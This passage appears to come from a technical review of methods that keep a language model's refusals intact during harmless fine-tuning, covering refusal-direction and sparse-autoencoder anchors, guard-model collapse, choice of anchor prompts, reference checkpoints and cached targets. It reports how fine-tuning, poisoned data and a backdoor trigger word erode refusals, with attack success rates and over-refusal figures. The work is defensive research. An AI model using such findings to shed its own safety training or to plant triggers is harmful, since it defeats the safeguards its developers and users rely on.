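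The 7B model became safer mainly by reasoning less. On harmful requests, the share of answers with a thinking trace fell from 60% after standard fine-tuning to 18% with the penalty. Answers with a trace were about as likely to be harmful as before (42% versus 39%).

Zhu and colleagues support their account by reporting that, across prompts, movement along the direction correlates with the change in harmfulness, at 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. They define movement towards refusal as positive, so a positive correlation fits their account only if they counted an increase in harmfulness as negative. They don't state whether they did.

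The problem arose only in these two models. Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B didn't give more harmful answers after training on the same kind of data, so the researchers had no reason to test the penalty on them.

### Anchoring features from a sparse autoencoder

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, replace the single direction with 100 features. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary:

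$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the *K* largest (64 to 256 in these experiments). The decoder then reconstructs the hidden state from them, and training minimises the reconstruction error. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

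The researchers trained the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. They selected the 100 features most important to safety on harmful prompts and recorded how strong each one was in the aligned model. During fine-tuning, the penalty is the squared change in those strengths on a batch of harmful prompts, with λ = 0.5. It measures drift on harmful requests, unlike ProCon without safety data and the Safety-Direction Penalty. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar penalty on autoencoder features against emergent misalignment.

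The quality of the anchor depends on the autoencoder, which took about 6.5 hours to train on one A800 graphics processor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that poor training settings can cause features to collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. The hard cut-off at *K* features is another weakness. If fine-tuning pushes a safety feature out of the top *K*, its strength becomes zero and it stops receiving a gradient, so the penalty can no longer pull it back directly.

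The penalty is one half of a method called CWAC ("coupled weight and activation constraints"). The other half constrains the updates to one feed-forward matrix in each chosen layer so that the matrix's output on harmful prompts barely changes.

### Are both constraints necessary?

Peng and colleagues claim that constraining only weights or only activations (their term for hidden states and features) is not enough. Their argument considers a layer that multiplies its input *h* by a weight matrix *W* and applies a function *f*. For small changes, its output changes by approximately

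$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \big(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\big)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Holding the weights removes the second term but leaves the first, and holding the input does the reverse.

This argument shows less than they claim. On a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers change, so fixing all the weights would fix every input too. The argument against a weight constraint therefore applies only when the constraint leaves some weights free, as CWAC's does. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so keeping the activations fixed at every layer would also keep the model's outputs fixed on the anchor prompts. The weakness of an activation constraint is instead that outputs on other prompts may still change.

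Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on film reviews, news classification and GSM8K. The table gives the harmful score (again the percentage of flagged answers) averaged over the three tasks. These averages are recalculated from the individual results because two of the published averages don't match them.

| Model | Standard | Weights only | Features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
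| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Either constraint alone removed at least half of the harmful answers. Combining them made three of the four models safer on average, but Mistral-7B was safer with the weight constraint alone on all three tasks. All four models had their highest average task accuracy with both constraints.

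Small differences in this table aren't very reliable, because the full method's harmful score on Llama-2 with film reviews is 9.9% in the main experiments but 15.8% in the ablation. The researchers don't report harmful scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much fine-tuning contributed to the scores of 50% to 65%. They also don't explain why their Llama-2 model reached 71% on GSM8K after standard fine-tuning, far above the 42% that Qi and colleagues measured for the chat model.

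### A guard model that collapsed

Companies also fine-tune guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chat model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. One of them, IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

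Their penalty holds hidden states along 32 directions at each of several layers. To find these directions, they take the hidden states for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, subtract each group's average, and add amplified copies of the difference between the two averages. A singular value decomposition then gives the directions along which these data vary most. One of them should be close to the usual refusal direction, but most of the others describe differences among the harmful prompts or among the harmless ones, which may have nothing to do with safety.

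The prompt set is also small. Because of repeats, it has only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones, so their hidden states can vary in at most 57 directions. Holding 32 of those directions fixed is closer to anchoring the whole hidden state on these prompts than the word "subspace" implies.

The loss weights each direction separately:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat F_\ell \odot U_\ell^{\top}\big(h^{\theta}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

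*U* holds the 32 directions and *F̂* their weights. Hossain and colleagues call these Fisher weights, but compute them as the average squared size of the hidden states along each direction, so they don't measure how sensitive the output is, as the Fisher information in EWC does. The method also raises λ when the task and penalty gradients conflict.

With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts. The test used 20 prompts and counted refusals by keyword search, so the three rates correspond to 17, 0 and 15 refusals. The recovery is too large to be chance, but the penalty may not have restored safety specifically. After standard fine-tuning, the model refused none of the prompts, but it gave no harmful answers either, because all its outputs were off-topic or incoherent. Its hidden states also no longer differed between harmful and harmless prompts. This looks like a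 general breakdown, and the researchers don't report whether the model could still do anything else.

The keyword search also works poorly for guard models. It counted LlamaGuard-3 as refusing only 5% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, probably because the model normally outputs a label such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal. The rate rose to 15% after standard fine-tuning and 25% with the penalty, but these figures are weak evidence of how well the model classifies requests.

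The evidence for the third model, WildGuard, is better because it includes four benchmarks with LlamaGuard-3 as judge. Overall attack success was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after standard fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. Yet the penalty hardly changed the average drift within the 32 directions (17.21 without it, 17.17 with it). In Granite Guardian, most refusals had returned when drift was still 63% as large as it was without the penalty. Reduced drift along the chosen directions therefore can't fully explain the gains.

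### Does the old direction still mean refusal?

All four methods fix their directions or features before fine-tuning. If the model comes to represent refusal differently, the penalty may preserve a direction or feature that no longer controls behaviour. In the two-dimensional example, suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful average from (4, 5) to (8, 2) and leaves the harmless average at (1, 1). The harmful average's position along the old direction is still 6.4, so the penalty is zero. But the difference between the averages is now (7, 1), and the new refusal direction is 45 degrees from the old one.

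Of the four teams, only Du and colleagues report extracting the direction again after training with their penalty. With ProCon, the direction stayed closer to the original in all three models, especially in the deep layers. The version with the early penalty and safety data kept it closest. This suggests that the large rotation in the example did not happen in their models. They didn't test whether adding or removing the old direction still changed the fine-tuned models' refusals, which would be more direct evidence.

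Some of the measured drift may also be sampling error. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) estimated refusal directions repeatedly from resampled prompts, without any training in between. The cosine similarities were mostly above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B models. A similarity of 0.8 after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without the same check on the original model.

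Other studies suggest that refusal directions can survive further training, though under different conditions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that in OLMo models, directions extracted after supervised fine-tuning remained closely aligned with those of the final chat model. The later training stages were part of the developers' own post-training, which is meant to preserve refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that four to six directions identified at different stages of a safety-training method could still cause refusals in each finished model.

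The old direction also seems to keep some of its meaning after benign fine-tuning without an anchor. In Cao and colleagues' weakened models, refused and answered requests still differed in their positions along it.

Only *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which trains models to refuse even when their refusal direction is suppressed, describes trying to update the direction during training as a remedy. The continually updated direction was very unstable. It often failed to induce refusals when added or to prevent them when removed, so the researchers fixed the direction in advance.

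A single direction may also be too narrow from the start. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction, and the layers that Zhu and colleagues left unpenalised show how drift can continue where the anchor does not apply. Anyone using such a penalty should therefore extract the direction again after training and retest whether adding or removing the old one changes refusals. If the old direction no longer controls refusals, a low penalty does not show that the anchor worked.

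## Choosing the prompts on which to match the aligned model

Every anchor except a weight penalty compares the two models on particular inputs. It constrains the fine-tuned model's behavior on other inputs only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. For example, adding safety examples to the harmless training data helped ProCon protect refusals better. A developer has to choose the anchor prompts and the answers along which to compare the models' predictions.

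### What each kind of prompt holds in place

The main candidates are the user's own training examples, harmful requests, general harmless instructions and borderline prompts. Borderline prompts are harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" from the XSTest benchmark.

| Anchor prompts | Held in place | Left free | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's training examples | Behaviour and wording on the task | Answers to harmful requests | Refusals weaken, or the penalty blocks the task |
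| Harmful requests | Refusals of these and similar requests | Answers to harmless requests | The model refuses too much |
| General harmless instructions | Helpfulness, style and general skills | Refusals | Refusals weaken while the penalty stays near zero |
| Borderline prompts | Willingness to answer alarming but harmless requests | Refusals of real harm | The aligned model's own over-refusal persists |
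| Mixture | Some of each | Whatever the mixture omits | A large group outweighs a small one |

A toy model shows how refusals can disappear without any divergence on harmless prompts. Suppose that the lead of "refuse" over "comply", in logits, is

$$\text{lead} = a + b \times (\text{harmful aim}) + c \times (\text{alarming words})$$

where each feature is 0 or 1. The sigmoid function turns the lead into a probability of refusing. The table gives that probability in percent for an aligned model and for three ways in which it could change.

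| Model | *a*, *b*, *c* | Harmless, calm words | Harmless, alarming words | Harmful, alarming words | Harmful, calm words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | −4, 7, 1 | 2 | 5 | 98 | 95 |
| Lost refusals | −4, 2, 1 | 2 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Reacts to words | −4, 1, 7 | 2 | 95 | 98 | 5 |
| Refuses everything | 4, 0, 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The model that has lost its refusals matches the aligned model on every harmless prompt, so a penalty computed on those prompts is zero at any λ. On a harmful request in alarming words, the divergence from the aligned model to this one is 1.2 nats.

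Harmful requests alone are not enough either. If they all use alarming words, the penalty is also zero for the model that refuses everything. Adding harmless prompts in calm words raises the penalty for that model, but not for the one that reacts to alarming words. That model refuses to help kill a Python process and helps with politely worded crimes, so the penalty detects its change only if the prompts include borderline ones or harmful requests in calm words.

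Real models have far more than three parameters, so matching the aligned model on any practical set of prompts leaves some of their behaviour unconstrained. Matching it on harmless prompts can still protect refusals, because the model uses the same weights to respond to harmless and harmful prompts. In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, matching hidden states on the user's own data protected refusals in this way.

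No published experiment appears to keep the matching loss fixed and vary only the kind of prompt. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they added safety examples to the training data as ordinary text. They sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, then added 50 of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Over ten random draws, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most and kept the model helpful. But when they added too many safety examples, the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

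Penalising drift on harmful prompts also seems useful. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless training examples by how much they endanger refusals. Models fine-tuned on the low-risk examples had very low KL divergence from the aligned model on HEx-PHI.

### Defences that expect harmful training data

In benign fine-tuning, the training data contain no harmful prompts, so the developer has to supply them. Defences that expect harmful examples in the user's data can do damage when there are none. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) tested several of these defences on harmless data. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. The rate before fine-tuning was 4.5%.

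| Method | Medical data | Finance data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Vaccine | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| SAP | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| EWC | 9.5 | 78.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 88.5 |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Vaccine simulates shifts in the hidden states by moving them in the direction that most increases the task loss. That direction may point away from harmful behaviour if the training data include harmful answers, but the researchers argue that it points towards harmful behaviour if the answers are harmless. SAP guides its perturbations with a classifier trained on harmful examples. Harmless data never trigger the classifier, so the direction of the perturbations is arbitrary.

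The proposed method also trains against perturbations, but it searches for them using the KL divergence from the frozen aligned model. A second term penalises drift in the hidden states of the most vulnerable layers. With both parts, attack success after training on programming data was 2.5%, and the model solved 78% of the problems in a programming benchmark, against 72% after standard fine-tuning. These results support comparing the model explicitly with the aligned model, though they don't show how much each part contributed. They also show that a defence that succeeds on poisoned data won't necessarily succeed in benign fine-tuning. Vaccine had been slightly better than no defence in the stress tests by Lu and colleagues.

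### Whose answer the comparison follows

A prompt alone allows a comparison only up to the first token of the response. Comparing later tokens requires giving both models the same partial response, which can come from three sources.

The developer can compute the penalty on the aligned model's own answers, generated once before training. Averaged over these answers, the summed penalty equals the full divergence from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one. The answers to harmful prompts are mostly refusals, so the penalty covers how a refusal continues but rarely how an answer continues after a harmful opening.

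Answers from a dataset are convenient, but their wording may be unlike what either model would write. If the answers are harmful, the aligned model often stops refusing once it is given part of one, so matching it there needs a workaround, such as the answer-only reference that Wang and colleagues used in PACT.

Samples from the model in training cover the mistakes it is currently making, and they give the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the aligned one, rather than the reverse. The developer has to generate new answers throughout training, which is slow. If a sample starts by complying, most of the useful penalty falls on the first few tokens, because the aligned model, given those tokens, may continue the answer the same way.

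### Matching probabilities instead of refusal text

Matching the aligned model's probabilities along the text of a refusal gives more information per example than training on the refusal itself. Matching moves each token's probability towards the aligned model's, as the KL gradient given earlier shows. Training on the refusal has the same form of gradient, but its target is 1 for the token that the refusal contains and 0 for every other token. If the refusals are samples from the aligned model, the two gradients are equal on average. But one refusal supplies only one sample at each position, while the matching loss uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

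Suppose the aligned model opens a refusal with "I" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "As" 10%, and fine-tuning hasn't changed this yet. The matching loss then has zero gradient. Training on a stored refusal that starts with "Sorry" gives a gradient that pushes the logit for "Sorry" up by 0.7 and the logit for "I" down by 0.6, although nothing needed correcting. If there are only a few stored refusals and training repeats them over many passes, the model can learn their exact wording instead of keeping its own range of refusals.

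In *SafeGrad*, the gradient-surgery paper mentioned earlier, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on refusal text with matching the aligned model's distribution. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of which were harmful, and tested it on 1,000 harmful prompts. With 10 safety examples, Llama Guard 3 flagged 31.5% of the model's answers after training on refusal text and 4.6% after distribution matching. Training on refusal text required at least 100 safety examples to reach comparable safety.

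SafeGrad also changes the task update when it conflicts with safety. At each step, the method computes one gradient for the task and one for the safety loss. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task would worsen safety, so the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safety}}}{\|g_{\text{safety}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safety}}$$

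For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), their dot product is −2. The method removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, which leaves (3, 0), and then adds the safety gradient multiplied by the penalty strength.

The experiments suggest how much each part contributes. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 54.1% after standard fine-tuning and 32.7% when the researchers mixed safety examples into the data. It fell to 11.7% with gradient surgery and refusal text, and to 4.4% with gradient surgery and matching. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 93% and 95% throughout. Gradient surgery with matching used the most graphics memory, at 27.7 gigabyte-hours, compared with 14.4 for surgery with text and 7.3 for standard fine-tuning.

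Gradient surgery probably has little effect in benign fine-tuning. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data and fell steadily as the share of harmful data rose, reaching −0.16 when all the data were harmful. When the gradients don't conflict, SafeGrad is equivalent to a KL penalty on safety prompts. Even if the cosine is near zero, the curvature effect that Springer and colleagues describe could cause the task update to weaken refusals later in training. Yi and colleagues measured harm only after training on poisoned data, so we can only infer that their penalty helps on harmless data.

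### Letting the model write its own answers

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence on who should write the answers. Its method is meant to restore weakened safety in reasoning models, not to anchor a model during task training, but a developer can use the same method to build an anchor set.

A frozen copy of the model answers both harmful and harmless prompts. Before the harmful prompts only, the researchers insert an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Llama Guard 3 then removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest, with the inserted instruction removed from the prompts.

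The argument for this recipe starts from the safety filter. Let α be the probability that the frozen model's answer to a prompt passes the filter, and let *p*⁺ be the model's distribution over the answers that pass. For any target distribution *r* that contains only passing answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the same whatever target the developer chooses. The second is zero only when *r* = *p*⁺, so the model's own filtered answers are the closest safe target. If 99% of its answers to a harmless prompt pass, the unavoidable divergence is 0.01 nats. Using a different model's answers increases the divergence unless that model has the same distribution over passing answers.

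The result is exact for harmless prompts. For harmful ones, the inserted instruction can change which refusals the model is most likely to give, so its answers no longer follow *p*⁺. Lee and colleagues prove that their targets are still closer on average than another model's if this distortion is smaller than the other model's total excess divergence. They don't show that this condition holds in their experiments. As indirect support, they report that the frozen Qwen3-1.7B predicted its own safety data with a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for a dataset written with a larger model's help. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens. Low perplexity can also mean that the answers are less varied.

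The table gives results for Qwen3-4B in percent. The three harm benchmarks measure how often the model gives harmful answers, XSTest measures how often it refuses harmless prompts, and reasoning is average accuracy on four tests. SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same prompts, but SafeChain's answers come from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Reasoning |
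|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 8.3 | 43.0 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| Refusals with a fixed reasoning text | 33.1 | 3.2 | 36.2 | 32.0 | 74.3 |
| SafeChain | 43.7 | 41.2 | 39.7 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 77.2 |

The model's own answers worked far better than the larger model's, and over-refusal rose by only 2 points. The advantage over other datasets isn't universal, since on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B a dataset of 1,000 examples written with a larger model gave lower harm, but also lower reasoning accuracy.

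Training on another model's answers can be damaging even if the two models are about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Removing the reasoning from the refusals but keeping it in the harmless answers also reduced Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy, from 77.2% to 57.8%. An anchor set for a reasoning model should therefore include that model's reasoning.

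Another variant replaced the text loss on harmless prompts with KL(aligned‖fine-tuned) over the full vocabulary. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average of the three harm rates and the over-refusal rate fell from 29.7% to 26.4%, while reasoning accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.5%. This result on harmless prompts agrees with SafeGrad's finding that probabilities are more useful than text.

Another version of the same model used answers sampled during training and matched a frozen copy that was given the refusal instruction. Its average harm and over-refusal rate was 28.9% and its reasoning accuracy was 45.7%, about the same as the variant with stored answers and KL. But it took 37.2 hours, compared with 3.45 hours including data generation. The two versions also compute the divergence in opposite directions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the answers. Given the difference in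 time, stored answers are clearly the better starting point.

### How many anchor prompts

A very small number of prompts can be enough in stress tests. Lu and colleagues varied the number of harmful prompts on which they anchored the last hidden state, drawing the prompts at random and repeating each test three times. Anchoring on a single prompt cut the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. Training took 1.07 times as long with the default of eight prompts as without the anchor, and 1.18 to 1.39 times as long with sixteen or more, which brought no proportionate benefit.

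SafeGrad shows a similar plateau. Its harmful score was 4.6% with 10 safety examples, 3.5% with 20, and between 3.7% and 3.9% with 50 to 200. *Safety at One Shot* reports that training on one safety example after fine-tuning can restore safety in five models. It attributes this to gradients from safety examples lying mostly in a few shared directions, so that one example changes the weights in much the same way as many examples would.

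Training on refusal text usually takes more examples. Pham and colleagues compared randomly chosen safety examples with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm, again added to harmless Alpaca data. The table gives attack success rates on SALAD-Bench in percent.

| Examples added | Random | Refusals, balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
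| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples and hardly mattered with 500 or more. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, apparently without safety training. If so, it had to learn to refuse from the examples, which should take more data than preserving refusals it had already learned.

Selection can matter more in larger sets. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) repaired a reasoning model with 700 examples chosen from a set of 40,000, and reached safety comparable to training on the full set. Similar results took 21,566 examples when they were chosen by keyword and 5,616 when they were chosen with a safety classifier.

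### Would one anchor cover distant harms and languages?

Lu and colleagues explain the success of a single anchor by the clustering of harmful requests around it. Their explanation relies on hidden states varying continuously, so that a penalty at one point also affects nearby points. The researchers also found that harmful requests were still tightly clustered around the anchor after training with it.

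The evidence for this covers a narrow range of harms. The 100 harmful requests compared with the bomb question came from BeaverTails, which also supplied the harmful training and test prompts. Published samples from those 100 include a request for the cheapest and easiest way to make a bomb, and others about drugs, theft and poisoning. The three sets have no prompts in common, but they are similar in style and cover many of the same topics. A low harmful score therefore shows that the anchor generalises within BeaverTails-style questions.

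The continuity argument also assumes that fine-tuning moves prompts in the same way if they are close together in the aligned model. This may not hold even for nearly identical prompts. In the backdoor experiment, for example, a single trigger word undid refusals. The anchor did protect against that trigger, but the argument doesn't guarantee such protection.

Evidence is mixed on whether an English anchor would help in other languages. Languages share a refusal direction, which gives some hope that it would. But Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in English in the model whose Korean refusals weakened, so an anchor on English prompts would probably have had little drift to correct.

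The same doubt applies to harms that don't resemble the anchor prompts, such as medical advice that is dangerous only for a particular patient. The 24 prompts in Lu and colleagues' default pool are all in English and mostly ask about crime and violence. Neither their experiments nor SafeGrad's test an anchor set in one domain or language against harms in another. The plateau at 10 or 20 prompts means only that more prompts from the same source add little, so prompts from a different source might still help.

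### Similarity to the training data

Some results suggest choosing safety examples that resemble the user's data. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. After each task update, the method checks the loss on safety examples and corrects the weights if the loss is above a threshold. Attack success was 68.8% when the safety examples had low similarity to the training data and 11.4% at moderate to high similarity. It rose to 16.6% when the examples were so similar that they covered only a narrow range of harms.

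This result may not apply to benign fine-tuning. Each safety example is scored by its similarity to the closest training example. Harmful requests are unlikely to resemble mathematics problems, so the closest match was probably one of the harmful examples in the data. The experiment would then show that it helps to practise refusing requests like the attacker's, and harmless data contains no such requests.

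The method's way of adding diversity is useful in any case. It favours sets of examples whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. For two examples with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.19 for a near-duplicate pair at *s* = 0.9 and 0.99 for a dissimilar pair at *s* = 0.1.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found what looks like the opposite effect at an earlier stage. They safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B themselves, using refusals that were most similar to the later fine-tuning data, least similar to it, or chosen without regard to similarity. They then fine-tuned each version on harmless data without a defence. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, as judged by a moderation model.

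| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| Samsum | 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Samsum | 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |

Safety training on the least similar examples was the most durable in all four rows, though most of the gaps are small and could be due to chance in any single row. The amount of data mattered at least as much. With all of the roughly 7,700 examples, the rates were 32.3% for Alpaca and 29.7% for Samsum.

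The two findings are compatible. The effect of safety examples used before fine-tuning has to last through it, and Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to those examples weaken that effect more easily. Examples used during fine-tuning can correct the damage as it happens, so similarity may help there. It makes sense for an anchor set to include some harmful requests from the user's domain, but not only those.

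### Building a set

No experiment has tested a complete recipe for benign fine-tuning. The following procedure combines the results above with the gaps they leave.

1. Set the test prompts aside first, including tests of over-refusal and every language the model will serve. Remove close paraphrases of them from the anchor candidates as well as exact copies. If XSTest is the over-refusal test, the borderline anchors have to come from elsewhere.
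2. Collect harmful requests across categories of harm, languages and styles, including calmly worded ones and some from the user's domain. A few for each combination of category and language is a reasonable start.
3. Sample several answers to each request from the aligned model. Keep the requests that it reliably refuses, and set aside those it answers, because matching it there would preserve the failure. Lee and colleagues found that filtering of this kind doesn't repair a weak model. With five samples, a request that the model handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing. For an anchor that is acceptable, since its purpose is to preserve refusals that already exist.
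4. Add borderline prompts that the aligned model answers helpfully, along with general harmless instructions. Start with about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, and add more borderline prompts if over-refusal rises.
5. Store the aligned model's own answers, using the chat template, system prompt and reasoning mode that the finished model will use. Check them with a safety classifier, then match the full distribution along them. Include the user's training examples only if the aligned model doesn't confidently contradict their answers.
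6. Give each group its own weight and record its divergence separately, so that a large harmless group can't hide drift on harmful requests. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) similarly keeps its safety data, part of which clinicians have validated, separate from the task data and has a setting for the influence of the safety data.
7. Draw a small batch from the set at each training step, as SafeGrad does. The cost then depends on the batch size, and the set can cover more harms and languages without slowing training.
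8. In a trial run, leave one category of harm and one language out of the anchor. If the model drifts much further on those prompts than on the anchored ones, the anchor isn't reaching them, and the final set needs examples of each category and language that matters.

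## Choosing the reference model and computing its targets

The anchor's targets are the aligned reference model's probabilities or hidden states on the prepared anchor prompts and answers. The developer has to choose which checkpoint supplies them and whether to compute them during training or in advance. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. Training runs normally, but the anchor protects less than it should.

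### Which checkpoint to use

For a first round of fine-tuning, the natural reference is the released chat model. Kaczér and colleagues "presume" this model to be aligned. That presumption is worth testing, because an anchor also preserves the reference's faults. A developer who finds any should do extra safety training before fine-tuning, then use the resulting checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference.

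Choosing a reference is harder when a model goes through several rounds of fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and, like anchoring, compares it with a frozen reference. In Hugging Face's widely used training software, the default reference is the model as it was before the current training began, according to the *DPO Trainer* guide. In a second round, the default reference is therefore a model that the first round has already changed.

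Small losses can then add up unnoticed. Suppose the aligned model's logit for refusing some harmful request is 4 higher than its logit for complying, and each round of fine-tuning shrinks this gap by 1.

| Round | Probability of refusing | KL from the previous round's model | KL from the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 98.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.031 | 0.073 |
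| 3 | 73.1% | 0.067 | 0.241 |

Keeping the last checkpoint that passed the safety tests as the reference prevents this, provided that passing requires matching the released model's refusal rates. If each checkpoint only has to come close to the one before it, the reference drifts in the same way. But on general instructions or task examples, an older reference pulls the model away from what the earlier rounds taught it, so it is best suited to anchors on harmful requests.

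The reference can be a moving average that follows the model during training. Hugging Face offers this as an option for DPO. Its default settings replace the reference every 512 steps with a mix of 60% current model and 40% old reference. After five updates, the original model's share is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the anchor slows drift but doesn't limit the total.

A moving average of weights smooths noisy training but lags behind the current model. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) tries to correct this, but the lag is useful in an anchor because the aligned model's weights still contribute to the average. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a moving-average reference preserves refusals, so a fixed reference is safer.

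### Three ways to get the targets

The most general way to compute the targets is to keep a frozen copy of the aligned model in memory and run it on every anchor batch. An 8-billion-parameter copy at two bytes per parameter takes 16 GB. Hugging Face's *Training customization* guide shows how to load the reference with 8-bit weights, which roughly halves the memory. But rounding the weights changes the targets, so the developer should first measure the divergence between the 8-bit and original models on the anchor prompts.

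With LoRA, running a forward pass with the adapter (the set of added matrices) switched off removes the need for a second copy of the model. Kaczér and colleagues note that this adds very little memory. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page suggests the same technique for DPO.

Switching the adapter off only restores the weights underneath it. If the developer has merged an earlier round's adapter into those weights, the result is the merged model, not the released one. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide also warns that the original outputs don't come back if training has updated the model's bias terms. Some ways of initialising the adapter, including OLoRA, PiSSA and LoRA-GA, change the underlying weights before training starts. The default initialisation avoids this by setting one of the two added matrices to zero, so the adapter has no effect until the first update.

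The developer can also compute the targets once before training and store them, so that training needs neither a second model nor an extra reference pass. This only works for fixed texts, so it can't be used for a penalty on answers that the model samples during training.

### How much storage a cache needs

Suppose the anchor set has 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, or 200,000 positions. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. The table assumes two bytes for each stored value and four bytes for each token ID.

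| Stored at each position | Size per position | Size for 200,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for the full vocabulary | 0.26 MB | 51 GB |
| Hidden states after all 32 layers | 0.26 MB | 52 GB |
| Last hidden state only | 8 KB | 1.6 GB |
| The 100 most likely tokens | 0.6 KB | 0.12 GB |
| Probability of the answer's token only | 2 bytes | 0.4 MB |

Developers usually do not need to store the full logits, because they can recompute them, apart from rounding, from the normalised last hidden state, which takes 8 KB. The calculation has to use the aligned model's output matrix. According to Hugging Face, LoRA does not adapt this matrix even when set to adapt all linear layers. Full fine-tuning does change it, so the developer needs to keep a frozen copy, which takes about 1.05 GB.

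The smallest cache is enough for the first-token constraint of Qi and colleagues, which uses only the probability of each training token, but it is not enough to compute a KL penalty over the full vocabulary. The values that Hugging Face's DPO trainer can compute in advance are not enough for that penalty either, because DPO needs only the probabilities of the given answers.

### The error from storing only the top logits

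Storing only the most likely tokens saves more space but loses the tail, which is the probability of all the others. Let *M* be the total probability of the stored tokens. A simple approach is to divide their probabilities by *M* so that they add up to one. This makes the target more confident than the aligned model. With the aligned-to-fine-tuned order, an unchanged model then has a penalty of

$$-\ln M$$

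If the stored tokens cover 95% of the probability, the penalty starts at 0.051 nats. Its gradient pushes the probability of the remaining tokens towards zero, so the anchor itself makes the model drift from the reference.

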